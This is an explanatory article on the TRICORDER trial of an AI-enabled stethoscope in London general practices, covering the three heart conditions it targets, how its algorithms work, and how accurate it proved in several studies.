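# The Lancet trial of an AI stethoscope in NHS general practice (TRICORDER)

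## Three heart conditions and how general practice finds them

TRICORDER was a randomised trial of an AI stethoscope in general practices of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The instrument, the Eko DUO, records heart sounds and a one-lead electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity) and sends both to algorithms that look for heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. Researchers led from Imperial College London randomly assigned 205 practices to receive the instrument or carry on as before. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* places all of them in London, though the plan had also included North Wales. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) reported in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* that after 12 months the practices with the AI stethoscope had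 diagnosed no more heart failure than the others. According to Imperial's own announcement, Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, patients examined with the instrument were newly diagnosed with heart failure nearly twice as often as patients not examined with it, and with an irregular heart rhythm three times as often.

### The three conditions

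In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. Often the problem is in the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood around the body, which either contracts too weakly or is too stiff to fill properly. Doctors tell these apart by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves it at each beat. A stiff ventricle can pump out a normal share of its blood and still deliver too little, because it took in too little. An ejection fraction of 40% or less counts as reduced, 41% to 49% as mildly reduced, and 50% or more as preserved, provided the heart also has structural changes such as a thickened wall. These bands come from *Chronic heart failure in adults* (2018), the current guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), last updated in September 2025.

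This distinction matters for an AI stethoscope because the heart failure algorithm looks for an ejection fraction of 40% or less. A breathless patient with a stiff ventricle can therefore correctly test negative for a reduced ejection fraction and still have heart failure. Fuat (2026), in *Heart failure*, reports that 920,000 people in England have a diagnosis and that about 63% of them are thought to have the reduced form, which leaves more than a third outside the algorithm's target. In August 2026 the European Society of Cardiology dropped the middle ejection fraction band and set a single threshold at 50%. The Pumping Marvellous Foundation, a patient charity, points out in *Heart Failure Watchlist Week Ending 6th September 2026* (2026) that this change does not by itself alter NICE's guidance.

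The average heart failure patient is 76 at diagnosis, according to NICE, and at that age breathlessness, tiredness and swollen ankles have many possible causes, including lung disease. *Survival and health economic outcomes in heart failure diagnosed at hospital admission* (Bachtiger, Kelshiker and colleagues, 2023) found that 91% of people in North West London with a new heart failure diagnosis already had at least one other long-term condition. A GP may also treat the symptom without finding the cause. *Health inequalities and trends in heart failure diagnosis in primary care* (Lawson, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that, of 412,173 people in England with a new diagnosis, 45.5% had earlier received a loop diuretic, a drug that clears excess fluid, typically 17 months before the diagnosis was recorded. Some of those prescriptions will have been for kidney disease, liver disease or stubborn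 high blood pressure.

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Many people with it feel nothing, and it can come and go, so the pulse may be regular at an appointment. Community Pharmacy England's *Briefing CVD Modern Service Framework* (2026) reports that significant numbers of people do not know they have it or other cardiovascular risk factors. An ECG taken during an episode confirms the diagnosis, and anticoagulant drugs then lower the risk of stroke. The benefit of searching for unsuspected cases is less certain. The trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), describes the evidence on whether screening programmes for atrial fibrillation reduce deaths or strokes as mixed.

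Valve disease, the narrowing or leaking of one or more heart valves, seems the condition best suited to detection by stethoscope, because turbulent blood flow often makes an audible murmur. But clinicians may not listen to the chest when a patient has come about something else, and they differ in what they hear. Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and Speranza-Sánchez (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, identify this variability as the main limit on the accuracy of listening. A murmur is only a sign, and confirming valve disease requires an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

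A patient can also have more than one of these conditions. Of the patients Lawson and colleagues studied, 39% had atrial fibrillation on record by the time they were diagnosed with heart failure. A faulty valve can cause heart failure.

### From symptoms to diagnosis

A GP who suspects heart failure cannot confirm it in the consulting room. The route that NICE recommends starts with a history and a physical examination, the point at which a stethoscope of either kind comes in. The GP then orders a natriuretic peptide test, which measures NT-proBNP, a substance that heart muscle releases under strain. Some practices take the blood themselves and others send the patient to a hospital for it. The result decides what follows:

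| NT-proBNP, nanograms per litre | What the GP does next |
|---|---|
| Below 400 | Looks for other causes of the symptoms; consults a heart failure specialist if the suspicion persists |
| 400 to 2,000 | Refers the patient for an echocardiogram and specialist assessment within 6 weeks |
| Above 2,000 | Refers the patient urgently, for the same assessment within 2 weeks |

The shorter limit exists because very high levels carry a poor prognosis. A level under 400 makes heart failure less likely but does not rule it out, and NICE applies this only to untreated patients. Diuretics, beta-blockers and several other common heart drugs lower the level, as do obesity and an African or African-Caribbean background. So if a GP has already prescribed a diuretic for swollen ankles, the blood test may be falsely reassuring. Sepsis, diabetes and diseases of the lungs, kidneys or liver can all raise the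 level. The test also cannot distinguish reduced from preserved ejection fraction.

An echocardiogram lets the specialist judge how well the left ventricle contracts and relaxes, and it also reveals important valve disease. NICE also asks for an ECG, which will detect atrial fibrillation if the rhythm is present during the recording. It asks for further tests where another illness might explain the symptoms. The lead physician of a specialist heart failure team, usually a consultant cardiologist, is responsible for the diagnosis. An AI stethoscope might start a patient on this route sooner, but the patient would still need the blood test, the scan and the specialist's assessment.

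Few patients complete the pathway "to time and target". Kelshiker and colleagues put the share at 10% in the protocol, without citing a study for the number. Two years earlier Bachtiger and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, had given 4%, based on older research. The share can't be tracked closely because, according to NICE's *Quality statement 1*, there are no routine national data even on the first step, how many patients had the blood test before their diagnosis. Access to echocardiograms outside hospital varies considerably by area. *Inpatient versus outpatient diagnosis of heart failure* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study of patients in Tayside, Scotland, suggests that where access is poor, patients may not be diagnosed until they have been admitted to hospital.

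### How often the diagnosis comes late

To justify the trial, Kelshiker and colleagues wrote in the protocol that 70% to 80% of new heart failure diagnoses come only after an emergency admission, although most of the patients had seen a GP beforehand. The 80% figure comes from an Imperial College study of people diagnosed between January 2010 and March 2013. According to Savill's (2018) summary of the study, *Patients with heart failure not being diagnosed in primary care*, nearly 80% were diagnosed in hospital, and GPs had followed NICE advice on investigation and referral for only a quarter of those with suggestive symptoms.

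Newer figures are lower. Bachtiger and colleagues found 68% among 34,208 patients in North West London between 2015 and 2020. Lawson and colleagues used a much larger sample from across England and found 46.8% for 2015 to 2019 and 51.8% for 2020, when the pandemic disrupted general practice. Different definitions of a hospital diagnosis may explain much of the gap. The London team included planned admissions, and only a fifth of their hospital patients had heart failure as the main diagnosis. Lawson and colleagues counted only unplanned admissions and treated planned ones as outpatient diagnoses. Lawson's team also suspects that gaps in general practice data inflated the older 79%. About half is therefore a better national estimate than 70% to 80% for diagnosis at an emergency admission. National figures for later years are scarce. The Alliance for Heart Failure (2026), which campaigns on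 the condition, has analysed late diagnosis in each area of England from 2021 to 2025, but its report was still a draft when it announced the work.

Half is still a large share, and it has risen from 33.9% in 2000 to 2004. Some of these cases were not missed chances, because a heart attack can cause heart failure within days. But two thirds of the patients diagnosed in 2015 to 2019 had an earlier record of symptoms or a loop diuretic, first entered a median of 35 months before diagnosis. Of that group, only 12.5% had a natriuretic peptide test in the six months before diagnosis, and 52.3% had no test or specialist referral in their GP records at all. These figures may overstate the missed chances, because breathlessness three years before a diagnosis may have had a different cause.

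Researchers differ on what to do about this. O'Hare's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics* quotes Bächtiger and Kelshiker, who helped to run the trial, as saying at its launch that GPs have "no accurate, easy-to-use tools" for a quick check, and that the pathway is long and rarely completed. Lawson and colleagues think GPs already have an accurate, cheap and widely available tool, the blood test, but do not order it often enough. If that is right, anything that prompts GPs to order more blood tests could help, whether or not it is a device.

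The benefit of an earlier diagnosis is also hard to measure. Bachtiger and colleagues paired 8,582 patients diagnosed in the community with 8,582 similar patients diagnosed in hospital. The community group's death rate was 22% lower over the first two years, but the difference had almost disappeared by six years. Health care after the diagnosis cost an average of £27,298 per patient in the community group and £29,783 in the hospital group. The £2,500 saving in the protocol comes from this difference of £2,485, most of which was due to emergency admissions. The team matched patients on age, sex, deprivation, other illnesses and previous health spending, but not on how advanced their heart failure was, and people with worse disease are more likely to end up in hospital. NIHR Imperial BRC's *AI stethoscope to diagnose heart failure earlier* states that the research "demonstrated" a saving of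 £2,500 for every patient diagnosed before emergency care. The research found a difference between two groups, and it remains unknown how much of that difference an earlier diagnosis would remove for the same patient.

The UK government's *Cardiovascular disease (CVD) modern service framework (MSF)* (2026), a ten-year plan for England, includes finding people with atrial fibrillation in one of its 12 priorities. Faster diagnosis of suspected heart failure ranks below these priorities, among the "wider actions". The NHS Health Check, the routine check for people aged 40 to 74, does not include the natriuretic peptide test.

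### The statistics behind the trial

The figures in the evidence on the AI stethoscope either measure how well a test sorts patients or compare two groups of patients.

Sensitivity is the percentage of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the percentage of people without it whom the test clears. O'Hare reports that the heart failure algorithm had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 80% in an earlier study of more than 1,000 NHS patients. If clinicians used a test with this accuracy on 1,000 people, 100 of whom had an ejection fraction of 40% or less, it would flag 91 of those 100 and miss 9. It would clear 720 of the other 900 and wrongly flag 180.

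The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Here the test flags 271 people, and 91 of them, or 34%, have the disease. This value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had it, the same test would flag about 9 of them along with 198 people without the disease, and the positive predictive value would fall to around 4%.

The trial compared groups using the incidence rate ratio, which is the rate of new diagnoses in one group divided by the rate in the other. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. Rates are given per 1,000 patient-years, where one patient-year is one registered patient followed for one year. For example, suppose practices with a new device record 24 diagnoses over 10,000 patient-years, and practices without it record 20 over the same number. The rates are 2.4 and 2.0 per 1,000 patient-years, so the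 ratio is 1.2, meaning a 20% higher rate of diagnosis with the device.

Chance alone will push such a ratio a little above or below 1, so researchers add a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies. In the death rates that Bachtiger and colleagues compared, the ratio of community to hospital deaths at two years was 0.780, with an interval from 0.722 to 0.841. The whole range lies below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At six years the ratio was 0.960, with an interval from 0.905 to 1.020, which fits a modest advantage, no advantage or a very slight disadvantage. When an interval includes 1, the data do not show a clear difference between the groups, but they do not prove that the groups are the same either. The main result of TRICORDER was a ratio of 0.94, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.02, which also includes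 1.

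## How the stethoscope turns a 15-second recording into three answers

The Californian company Eko Health makes the Eko DUO, the AI stethoscope in the trial. It has a diaphragm and detachable tubing, so a clinician can listen through it like any other stethoscope. It also has a microphone, which records the heart sounds, and two electrodes on the side that touches the patient. The electrodes record the one-lead ECG by measuring the changing voltage between two points on the skin. A standard hospital ECG has 12 leads, each showing the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. The DUO records a single view, which depends on where and at what angle the clinician holds it.

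### One examination

Under the trial's protocol, by Kelshiker and colleagues, the clinician places the device at the upper left edge of the breastbone and records for 15 seconds. Doctors call this the pulmonary position, after the heart valve they listen to there. *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence* (Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues, 2022) supports this choice. The researchers recorded 1,050 patients in London at four standard listening positions on the chest, then made a fifth recording while the patients held the device with a thumb on each electrode. The pulmonary position gave a usable ECG in 93% of patients, more than any other, and the ejection fraction algorithm also performed best there.

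The stethoscope sends the recording by Bluetooth to an app on the clinician's phone, which displays the waveforms. The phone sends the recording over Wi-Fi or the mobile network to Eko's cloud servers, which run the algorithms and return the results to the app. Neither the stethoscope nor the phone stores any data.

Eko Health (2023) matches the three conditions to three separate pieces of software, each with its own clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's summaries and the developers' papers give the most detailed public account of how the software works. The UK versions may differ in places, and the protocol allowed the trial team to supply newer hardware and software partway through. In the US documents, the possible results are:

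| Condition | Signal | Result that counts as "yes" | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced ejection fraction | ECG and heart sound | Low ejection fraction | Normal ejection fraction; poor ECG signal |
| Atrial fibrillation | ECG | Atrial fibrillation | Normal rhythm; unclassified; poor ECG signal |
| Valve disease | Heart sound | Structural murmur | Innocent murmur; no murmur |

### Reduced ejection fraction

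This algorithm began as a convolutional neural network that researchers at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, trained on 12-lead hospital ECGs. A network of this kind passes many short filters along the signal, each of which responds to a particular shape, and later layers combine the responses into larger patterns. Training adjusts the filters until the network's outputs match known answers as closely as possible. Here, the known answers were patients' ejection fractions, measured by echocardiogram. The hospital version flagged values of 35% or less, while the stethoscope version flags values of 40% or less.

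In *Automated detection of low ejection fraction from a one-lead electrocardiogram*, Attia, Dugan and colleagues (2022) adapted the network to work from a single lead. The original network processed each lead separately, except in one block that combined them. The team removed that block and retrained the rest, treating each of the 12 leads as a separate recording. They trained it on 35,970 patients, of whom 3,894 had an ejection fraction of 40% or less, and checked it on another 8,989. The network had no information about which lead it was processing, so it had to rely on patterns that appear from many angles. This suits a device that clinicians hold in slightly different ways. The team also scaled every ECG to the same height, ran it through the network both upright and inverted, and averaged the two scores, so that reversing the electrodes would not change the result.

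The version that Bachtiger and colleagues tested used only the first 10 seconds of the ECG, but its successor uses both the ECG and the heart sounds. *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* (Guo, Pressman and colleagues, 2025) describes three networks, one for the ECG, one for the sound and one for both together. All three are ResNets, a design in which shortcuts between layers make deep networks easier to train. To refine the ECG network and build the other two, Eko used 18,999 paired recordings from 1,852 people at eight sites, all of whom had an echocardiogram within 30 days. That is about ten recordings per person, so the training set was less varied than if each recording had come from a different person. The sound network is less accurate than the ECG network, but the combined network is more accurate than the ECG network alone.

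Each network produces a probability that the ejection fraction is 40% or less. The software averages the three and compares the result with a fixed threshold. Suppose the networks give 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5. The average is 0.53, so with a threshold of 0.5 the app would report a low ejection fraction. Eko chose its actual threshold on a separate set of recordings, picking the value that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

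A different threshold would give different answers from the same recordings. When Bachtiger's team lowered theirs from 0.443 to 0.341 at the pulmonary position, sensitivity rose from 72% to 85% and specificity fell from 87% to 70%. The clinician does not see how close a patient was to the threshold. Abramov, Cheema and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation of the DAMSUN-HF trial* that the algorithm sorts patients into two groups and does not estimate the ejection fraction itself. The label "normal ejection fraction" covers everything above 40%, including the 41% to 49% range that NICE counts as mildly reduced.

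### What a weak pump could leave in the signal

Diseases that weaken heart muscle often disturb its electrical activity too, so an ECG can show signs of poor pumping even though it does not measure pumping. Scar tissue from a heart attack conducts poorly, and a signal takes longer to cross an enlarged ventricle. Both widen the QRS complex, the sharp spike on the ECG as the ventricles activate. The T wave, which follows as they recover, may also change shape. Cardiologists have long known of these links, but each is weak. Many people with a wide QRS complex, for example, have a normal ejection fraction.

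ECG features that are each only loosely linked to a low ejection fraction can still be informative in combination. Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, used 40,994 hospital ECGs, each matched to an echocardiogram, to look for ejection fractions below 35%. They built a simple formula from five measurements: the width and depth of the QRS complex, the height of the T wave, the QT interval (the time the ventricles take to activate and recover) and the heart rate. The formula performed somewhat worse than a neural network with 159,153 adjustable parameters, but slightly better than the NT-proBNP blood test in patients who also had that test. A model with 555 measurements almost matched the network. Much of the information is therefore in features a doctor could measure with a ruler, but a doctor cannot easily weigh several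 small deviations against one another by eye, let alone hundreds.

This is indirect evidence about the AI stethoscope because Hughes and colleagues used 12-lead ECGs, and three of their five measurements came from leads that a device at the pulmonary position does not reproduce. *A Screening Method for Determining Left Ventricular Systolic Function* (2026) is more comparable because it used a single-channel ECG. Its models for an ejection fraction below 40% also drew on QRS width and T-wave measurements, but the results are very imprecise because so few patients had a value that low.

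The Eko algorithm probably responds to slow or abnormal electrical conduction in the heart, or to something that accompanies it. In Guo's study, 49% of the people it wrongly flagged had a wide QRS complex, compared with 13% of those it correctly cleared. Atrial fibrillation, pacemakers and left bundle branch block, a fault in electrical conduction to the left ventricle, were also more common in the wrongly flagged group. Conduction problems cannot fully explain the algorithm's mistakes, since 37% of the wrongly flagged people had none of these conditions or devices on record.

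The sound may also carry signs of a weak ventricle. The first heart sound comes mainly from the valves between the upper and lower chambers closing. A weak ventricle builds up pressure slowly, so this sound may be softer and come later after the start of the QRS complex. Eko's older software measures that delay, which a listener can't time without an ECG. A failing ventricle can also produce a third heart sound, a dull thud as blood rushes in. Many clinicians miss it because it is so low in pitch, but a microphone can record it.

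Researchers can only guess whether the networks use any of these sounds. Guo and colleagues leave it to future work to identify which features trigger a "low" result, and Attia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features matter for the ECG alone. Bachtiger's team printed examples of correctly and wrongly classified ECGs and could see no consistent difference. They also couldn't inspect the code, which belongs to the Mayo Clinic.

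Electrical changes might even appear before the heart's pumping weakens. Attia and colleagues report that people whom the 12-lead version wrongly flagged were nearly five times as likely to develop a low ejection fraction later as people it correctly cleared. Early electrical changes could explain this, but a simpler possible explanation is that the wrongly flagged people already had other heart disease that put them at risk.

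### Atrial fibrillation

The signal for atrial fibrillation is much better understood. In a normal rhythm, an electrical impulse crosses the upper chambers before each heartbeat and produces a small bump on the ECG, the P wave, just before the QRS complex. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers fire chaotically, so the P waves disappear and the gaps between beats vary without a pattern. At 75 beats a minute, a 15-second recording contains about 19 beats, which is usually enough for a trained person to recognise the rhythm. The algorithm helps by checking every recording, including those from patients whose clinician had no reason to look for atrial fibrillation.

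According to the FDA's 2020 summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Eko Analysis Software*, the algorithm is a neural network that uses only the ECG. An Eko white paper specifies that the network is convolutional. The FDA summary describes Eko's test recordings, which came from public databases and from 139 of the company's own patients. It does not describe the training data, identify who labelled them or give the threshold. No public evidence confirms that the network uses the absence of P waves and the irregular beat, though these are the obvious features for it to use.

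This is also the algorithm that "yes or no" describes least accurately. The FDA (2025) lists four possible results for the 2020 software, one of which is "unclassified". In Eko's own test, the software classified 544 of 732 recordings (74%) as either normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation and gave neither answer for the rest. It does not identify any other rhythm disorder, so a recording of one may end up in that remainder. Atrial fibrillation can come and go, so a correct "normal" result applies only to the 15 seconds recorded.

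### Valve disease

The murmur algorithm detects a sound that a doctor can often hear. A heartbeat has two main sounds. The first comes as the valves between the upper chambers and the lower chambers (the ventricles) close, and the second as the valves at the exits of the ventricles close. A narrowed or leaking valve adds noise, called a murmur, between these sounds. Its timing helps identify the fault. A narrowed aortic valve produces a murmur between the first and second sounds, while the ventricle contracts, whereas a leaking aortic valve produces one after the second sound, while the ventricle fills.

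Eko's 2020 software reported only whether a murmur was present. Its successor, which the FDA cleared in June 2022, works in four steps, according to the summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Eko Murmur Analysis Software (EMAS)*. The software first checks the sound quality, then locates the two heart sounds. Next, it classifies the recording as having no murmur, an innocent murmur (caused by normal blood flow through a healthy heart) or a structural murmur (which indicates a physical abnormality). Finally, it identifies which phase of the heartbeat any murmur falls in.

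*Deep Learning Algorithms to Detect Murmurs Associated With Structural Heart Disease* (Prince, Maidens and colleagues, 2023) reports that Eko trained the software's deep (many-layered) neural networks on more than 15,000 heart sound recordings. For the recordings in the FDA test, Eko combined several cardiologists' judgements of whether there was a murmur with the patients' echocardiograms. The echocardiograms matter because cardiologists who only listen can mistake an innocent murmur for a structural one.

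Even a correct "structural murmur" result does not identify the affected valve or show how severe the disease is, and some structural murmurs come from a hole between two heart chambers rather than from a valve. The algorithm also needs a murmur loud enough to record. A weak ventricle forces less blood through a narrowed valve, which may make the murmur fainter, so a patient with both conditions can be harder to identify than a patient with one.

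The recording position is also a compromise. The pulmonary position suits the ECG, but the murmur of a leaking mitral valve is usually loudest lower and further left, near the tip of the heart. In *Deep learning algorithm for automated cardiac murmur detection*, Chorba, Shapiro and colleagues (2021) tested an earlier Eko algorithm for specific valve diseases at the position appropriate to each valve. A single recording at the pulmonary position gives the software less information than recordings at those positions, unless the clinician moves the device and records again.

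### Poor recordings and lost connections

Movement, poor skin contact and background noise can spoil a recording, so Eko uses a separate neural network to judge signal quality before any diagnostic algorithm runs. Attia's team built one such network from 1,408 ECGs rated for quality. It graded each trace in two-second segments.

If the ECG is poor, the clinician gets no ejection fraction result, even if the sound is clear. If the ECG is good but the sound is poor, the software reports a result from the ECG network alone. A result of "normal ejection fraction" can therefore rest on more evidence in one patient than in another. In Guo's study, 9% of recordings produced no ejection fraction result. Research staff often have more time than a GP to position the device, although a GP can try again.

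The algorithms run only on Eko's servers, so a clinician without Wi-Fi or mobile data can still listen to the heart but gets none of the three answers. Kelshiker and colleagues excluded practices whose consulting rooms had connections too poor for the device, so the trial cannot show how well the AI stethoscope would work in such practices.

### Approved use and its limits

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates both the stethoscope and its algorithms. They carry the UKCA mark, a product safety mark, as Class IIa medical devices, the second lowest of four main risk classes. The mark allows clinicians to use them in patient care for their stated purpose. According to the protocol, that purpose covers their use in the trial to help detect heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, atrial fibrillation and valve disease during a routine examination.

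The US wording for the ejection fraction tool is more detailed. The FDA's 2024 summary, reproduced by Innolitics, describes software that helps clinicians identify an ejection fraction of 40% or less in adults at risk of heart failure, such as people with diabetes, high blood pressure or coronary artery disease. After a positive result, the clinician should consider an echocardiogram or a referral to a cardiologist. The result "is not a diagnosis", and a negative one does not rule out a low ejection fraction. The FDA cleared the tool because it was substantially equivalent to an existing algorithm for 12-lead ECGs. Neither the UK mark nor the US clearance showed whether giving GPs the device would lead to more diagnoses, which Kelshiker and colleagues described as unknown when they planned the trial.

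A low ejection fraction is not the same as heart failure. Some people have an ejection fraction below 40% but no symptoms, and doctors do not diagnose heart failure on that number alone. Others have heart failure with a preserved ejection fraction. The training data put every such patient in the "normal" group, so training pushed the algorithm to give them the same answer as people with healthy hearts.

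Abramov and colleagues warn that a clinician reassured by a negative result could miss another treatable cause of the symptoms. The other two algorithms offer some protection, because atrial fibrillation and valve disease often accompany a stiff ventricle and either could prompt further tests. They don't help when the patient has a regular rhythm and no murmur.

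## How accurate the algorithms were outside the trial

Researchers measure an algorithm's accuracy by using it on patients who also have a more reliable test, here an echocardiogram, and counting how often the two agree. The London study by Bachtiger and colleagues is the source of the figures that accompanied the launch of TRICORDER, a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 80% for a reduced ejection fraction. Those figures are for a more elaborate examination than the one used in the trial.

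### The London figures

Between February and May 2021, the London team recruited 1,050 adults who were attending seven NHS hospitals and community centres for an echocardiogram. Their average age was 62, and 105 of them had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Fifteen operators, including sonographers and senior medical students, made the recordings within 24 hours of the scan and without knowing its result. They had one attempt at each position. The accuracy depended on which recordings the team used and how it combined them:

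| Recordings used | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary position only | 979 | 84.8% | 69.5% |
| Pulmonary and handheld, positive if either is positive | 864 | 82.7% | 79.9% |
| Pulmonary and handheld, scores combined by logistic regression | 346 | 91.9% | 80.2% |

The launch figures match the last row, although 91.9% would normally round to 92%. Logistic regression is a statistical formula, used here to weight the two scores and combine them into a single probability. The team set the weights using 518 patients and tested the formula on the other 346. Only 37 of those 346 had a low ejection fraction, and the formula flagged 34 of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 78.1% to 98.3%. Bachtiger and colleagues call the model exploratory.

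Under the TRICORDER protocol, a clinician makes one recording at the pulmonary position, so the first row better shows how that version of the algorithm could perform in a single examination. The algorithm wrongly flagged about 30% of the patients whose ejection fraction was above 40%, compared with the 20% implied by the launch figures. Even the first-row results may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the team chose the threshold using the same patients whose results it reported.

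Some of the patients with these false positives were not healthy. The algorithm flagged 43% of patients with an ejection fraction of 41% to 50%, and 26% of those above 50%, which is the normal range. Some people in the first group have a milder or different kind of heart failure, and the researchers argue that they would need further tests anyway. The algorithm performed about equally well in men and women, in younger and older patients, and in White and non-White patients. Non-White patients made up 41% of the patients studied. The researchers did not help develop the stethoscope or the algorithm.

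### A larger American study

Guo and colleagues tested the newer software, which analyses heart sounds as well as the ECG, on 2,960 adult outpatients at four American health care networks. All had an echocardiogram within a week of the recording, and 210 (7.1%) had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The software had a sensitivity of 77.5% and a specificity of 78.3% from a single 15-second recording.

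The area under the curve, which summarises accuracy across all possible thresholds, was 0.85. It is the probability that the algorithm scores a randomly chosen patient with a low ejection fraction higher than a randomly chosen patient without one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The older, ECG-only software also reached 0.85 at the pulmonary position in London, but on different patients, so comparing the two scores does not show what the heart sounds add. On the American patients, Guo and colleagues found that the software did better with both signals than with the ECG alone.

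The study also reported a negative predictive value of 98%, meaning that 98% of the patients with a negative result had an ejection fraction above 40%. That figure is high partly because 93% of all the patients had an ejection fraction above 40%. A negative result lowered the chance of a low ejection fraction from 7.1% to 2.0%, which is useful, but the software missed more than a fifth of the patients who had one. Of the patients it flagged, 20.3% had a low ejection fraction.

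Accuracy also varied between patient groups. Specificity was 87% in people aged 31 to 50 but 71% in those over 70, the group in which a GP is most likely to suspect heart failure. It was 50% in patients with permanent atrial fibrillation, 41% in those with a pacemaker and 28% in those with left bundle branch block. These last groups were small, so the figures are imprecise, but they fit the earlier finding that conduction problems were common among people the software wrongly flagged.

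Guo and colleagues did not exclude people with known heart disease, and 55% of the patients with a low ejection fraction already had a diagnosis of heart failure or another disease of the heart muscle. The study therefore measured how well the software recognises a weak ventricle, which is only part of what a GP wants from it. Nine authors worked for Eko and held shares in it, and they were responsible for the algorithm and the data analysis.

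### Patients with severe symptoms

The best results for heart failure came from DAMSUN-HF, a study in Ghana. According to the review by Abramov and colleagues, the researchers examined 115 adults with breathlessness or swelling and sent them to a specialist centre for an echocardiogram. The cardiologists who read the scans did not know the algorithm's results. The algorithm flagged 62 of the 64 patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less, a sensitivity of 97%. Its specificity was 76%, and the area under the curve was 0.92.

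These patients were much sicker than most people who see a GP. Of those scanned, 59% had a low ejection fraction. Among all participants, 38% already had a heart failure diagnosis, and nearly three quarters had symptoms in the two most severe of four classes. Abramov and colleagues conclude that the study tested triage, which means deciding who most needs a scan when scans are scarce. They consider it weak evidence for screening, where most people have no disease.

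In October 2026, reports appeared that a digital stethoscope with AI had outperformed cardiologists in a study published in *NEJM AI*. Yesil (2026), in *AI Stethoscope Detects Heart Failure Better Than Cardiologists*, points out that doctors had already referred the study's patients for an echocardiogram. The cardiologists could use only a physical examination. In practice, a cardiologist who wants to know the ejection fraction orders a scan, so the result is weak evidence of how the device compares with cardiologists' usual practice.

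### A randomised trial in Nigeria

Accuracy studies cannot show whether a device leads to more diagnoses, because every patient has the scan regardless of what the algorithm finds. *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) addressed that question in women who were pregnant or had given birth in the past year. Some women develop a weak heart muscle around this time, and doctors easily miss it because pregnancy can cause similar symptoms. Nigeria has the highest reported rate in the world, about 1 in 96 deliveries.

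The team randomly assigned 1,232 women at six Nigerian hospitals to usual care or to screening for an ejection fraction below 50%. Staff screened women up to seven times during and after pregnancy, using both a digital stethoscope that analysed a one-lead ECG and a 12-lead ECG. Stethoscope screening identified 24 cases among 587 women (4.1%), while usual care identified 12 among 608 (2.0%). The odds ratio, which for a condition this rare is almost the same as the ratio of the two percentages, was 2.12 (confidence interval 1.05 to 4.27). The team estimated that staff would need to screen 47 women to find one extra case. The 12-lead ECG identified 20 cases, but this result was less clear because the confidence interval included 1.

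The stethoscope was also accurate in this group. At the first visit, if a positive result at any of three recording positions counted, it flagged 22 of the 23 women with an ejection fraction below 50% and wrongly flagged 18% of the others. Using only the best single position, it flagged 20 of the 23 and wrongly flagged 8% of the others.

The two groups differed in more than the AI stethoscope, so the stethoscope may not explain all of the doubling in diagnoses. Every woman in the screening group had an echocardiogram at the start, whereas a woman in usual care had one only if a clinician asked for it. Adedinsewo and colleagues partly corrected for this by counting a case in the screening group only if the algorithm had also flagged it, which excludes cases found by the extra scans alone. But a woman flagged at the first visit was still certain to have a scan, which is not guaranteed for a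 flagged patient in British general practice.

The additional diagnoses did not lead to fewer deaths either. Twelve women died in the screening group and three in usual care, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. But only five of the twelve deaths were cardiovascular, compared with all three in usual care, and the team reported no serious adverse events related to taking part. Deaths were one of several exploratory outcomes, and there were too few to support a firm conclusion.

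The accuracy results are also unlikely to apply to older patients. The women had a median age of 31, and few people that age have pacemakers, atrial fibrillation or the conduction faults that most often cause the algorithm to make errors.

### Valve disease

*Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening* (Rancier and colleagues, 2026) reports a primary care study of valve disease in 357 American patients aged 50 or over who were at risk of heart disease. The patients came from three sites in one area and had a median age of 70 (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). A primary care clinician listened to each patient with an ordinary stethoscope, and a study coordinator then made a digital recording for the algorithm to analyse.

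The algorithm had a sensitivity of 92.3% for moderate or severe valve disease, compared with 46.2% for the clinicians. The clinicians had a higher specificity, 95.6% compared with 86.9%. Their low sensitivity is consistent with the review *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease*, which puts GPs' sensitivity for significant valve disease at 44%.

The percentages are based on 13 patients, of whom the algorithm found 12 and the clinicians found 6. A standard 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 13 runs from about 64% to almost 100%. *Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled Digital Stethoscope Significantly Improves Point-of-Care Screening*, apparently an earlier version of the same study, gives 94.1% and 41.2% for 368 patients, which would fit the algorithm finding 16 of 17 cases and the clinicians finding 7. The algorithm found more cases than the clinicians in both versions, but the size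 of its advantage is uncertain. If all of the other 344 patients in the published version had a result, the algorithm wrongly flagged about 45 of them and the clinicians about 15, so finding six more cases meant about 30 more false positives.

The reference test matters even more than the small numbers. Rancier and colleagues defined a case by an echocardiogram together with experts' labels of whether the recording contained an audible murmur, so all 13 cases were patients whose valve disease could be heard. If the algorithm failed to flag a patient with a badly leaking valve but no audible murmur, that would not count as a missed case, although a GP would want to find that patient.

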